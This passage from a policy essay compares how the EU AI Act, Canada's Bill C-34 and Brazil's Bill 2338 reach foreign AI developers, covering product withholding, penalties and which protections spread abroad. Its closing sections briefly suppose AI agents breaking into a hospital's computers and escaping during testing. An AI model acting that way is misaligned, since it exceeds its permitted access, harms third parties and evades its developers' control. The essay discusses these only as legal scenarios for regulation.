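Since January 2026, a separate California law has also required developers of generative AI to describe their training data. So if the summaries become more detailed in 2027, the EU's template and much larger fines will be a likely reason, but not the only one.

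### What Europeans have gone without

Companies have often withheld AI products from Europeans instead of following one set of rules everywhere. Google's Bard reached the EU about two months after its wide release because Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Meta's AI assistant arrived in March 2025, roughly eighteen months after its American launch, following a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU until the spring of 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. OpenAI released its video generator Sora there about eleven weeks late and did not fully explain the delay.

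In 2024 Meta released Llama models that could interpret images, but its licences gave people living in the EU and companies based mainly there no right to use them. Meta cited the unpredictability of European regulation, and its main concern seems to have been privacy law. The licences still let Europeans use products that others had built with the models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a licence worded this way would probably not count as clearly excluding the EU market, since a company in Toronto could still build the model into a product for Germans.

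Companies that gave reasons mostly cited privacy and competition law, so these cases are weak evidence about the AI Act but better evidence about Bradford's fifth condition. A company can easily divide its services by country. It can also divide an open-weight licence on paper, but the division hardly works in practice once the file is online. The cases also show that Europe's size does not stop companies from withholding products there. In most cases the company came back within months, which a smaller market could not count on.

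### Europe, Canada and Brazil compared

The table uses the AI Act as amended in July 2026, the first-reading text of Bill C-34 and the Senate's text of Bill 2338.

| | EU AI Act (in force) | Canada's Bill C-34 | Brazil's Bill 2338 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial hook | Placing a model or system on the EU market; for systems, also use of the output there | A chatbot that is publicly accessible in Canada | AI systems "in Brazil", with no clause on foreign companies |
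| Duties on model developers | Yes, with more for systemic risk | Only if they also operate a regulated service | Yes, for general-purpose and generative systems |
| Local representative | Required for foreign model providers, with an exemption for some open models | Not required | Not required by the bill, but existing law often requires one |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is higher; 5% or C$20 million for disobeying an order | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infraction |
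| Removal from the market | The Commission can demand withdrawal or recall and fine a refusal | No express power | Authorities could suspend supply, but would probably need a court to block it |
| Market size | About 450 million people; economy of about US$20 trillion | About 42 million people; economy a little over US$2 trillion | About 213 million people; economy a little over US$2 trillion |

Canada would match the EU on fines but would regulate much less of what a developer does. Brazil would come closer to the EU on duties, but a frontier developer could treat its penalties as a small expense. Neither legislature can change the size of its market, shown in the last row. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025 for ChatGPT's search feature alone, while Canada probably has about ten million ChatGPT users in total. Brazil is closer to the EU in users than in income, which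 gives it more influence over a company seeking growth than over one seeking immediate profit.

### What reaches Toronto and São Paulo anyway

Canadians and Brazilians benefit most from the EU's rules when those rules concern the model itself. If the AI Office finds that a model gives too much help with biological weapons and the developer retrains it, a user in Calgary also gets the retrained model, unless the developer maintains a separate version for users outside the EU. Similarly, when a developer secures its model weights against theft because the Act requires it, this also protects people outside the EU whom the thieves might have harmed.

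Some copyright protection extends beyond the EU in the same way. A newspaper in Salvador can put a machine-readable opt-out on its website. A developer that follows such notices to comply with EU law will probably follow this one too, because checking every site for an opt-out is simpler than working out which owners European law protects. But if the developer ignored the notice, the newspaper would have no right under Brazilian law to enforce it.

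Developers can more easily confine protections in the user interface to Europe. Since August 2026, providers of chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Many show similar notices everywhere, but the Act does not require them to do so in Toronto. Similarly, if the Commission made a developer withdraw a model from the EU, Brazilians could still use it and would remain exposed to any fault that had prompted the withdrawal.

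The information providers send to the AI Office also mostly stays in Brussels. The Act protects its confidentiality, so a Canadian regulator has no right to read a developer's incident report or test results. The AI Office has to look for systemic risk "at Union level", so a chatbot that handled suicidal users badly only in Canada would be a low priority for it. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers in Recife but affected nothing in Europe might be outside its mandate.

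A country that relies on the EU also depends on how well the EU checks providers. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada proposed. Depending on its design, such a board might give Canada some of the information it now lacks.

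### Would the same words get the same result?

Countries outside Europe have borrowed from the Act. Brazil's Bill 2338 shares the Act's broad structure, with heavier duties for high-risk uses and a category for systemic risk. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign providers to appoint a local agent.

Copying the EU's rules would work best for duties that providers already carry out in Europe. If Canada required the documentation in article 53, a developer could send Ottawa much the same file that it prepared for Brussels. Compliance would cost little beyond lawyers' fees, and the developer would find it hard to justify refusing. Canada and Brazil could make this easier by accepting European documents instead of writing their own templates. A requirement to appoint a representative would also be easy to meet, since firms like Mätzler's already sell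 the service.

Brazil could also end the argument over whether Bill 2338 covers foreign companies by adding a sentence based on article 2 of the EU AI Act. It would not need to adopt the rest of the Act.

Copying the EU's wording would achieve much less where compliance is expensive. A developer follows a costly European rule because it wants to stay in the European market, but it might leave Canada over the same rule. To enforce the rules, Brazil would also need evaluators who can examine a frontier model, and the EU itself is short of them. Some Canadians and Brazilians care most about rules that have no European equivalent to copy. The AI Act does not require a chatbot to end a conversation about suicide or a developer to pay for Brazilian songs.

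A country that copied the Act would also take on the disputes over what it means. Bill 2338 already exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, in wording close to article 2 of the Act. If the EU's courts decide that the Act's exemption covers an agent that escapes during a test, a developer will cite the ruling in Brazil the next time an agent escapes. Brazil could avoid that by adding a sentence to the bill now, saying that the exemption ends when a system under test gains access to someone else's computers.
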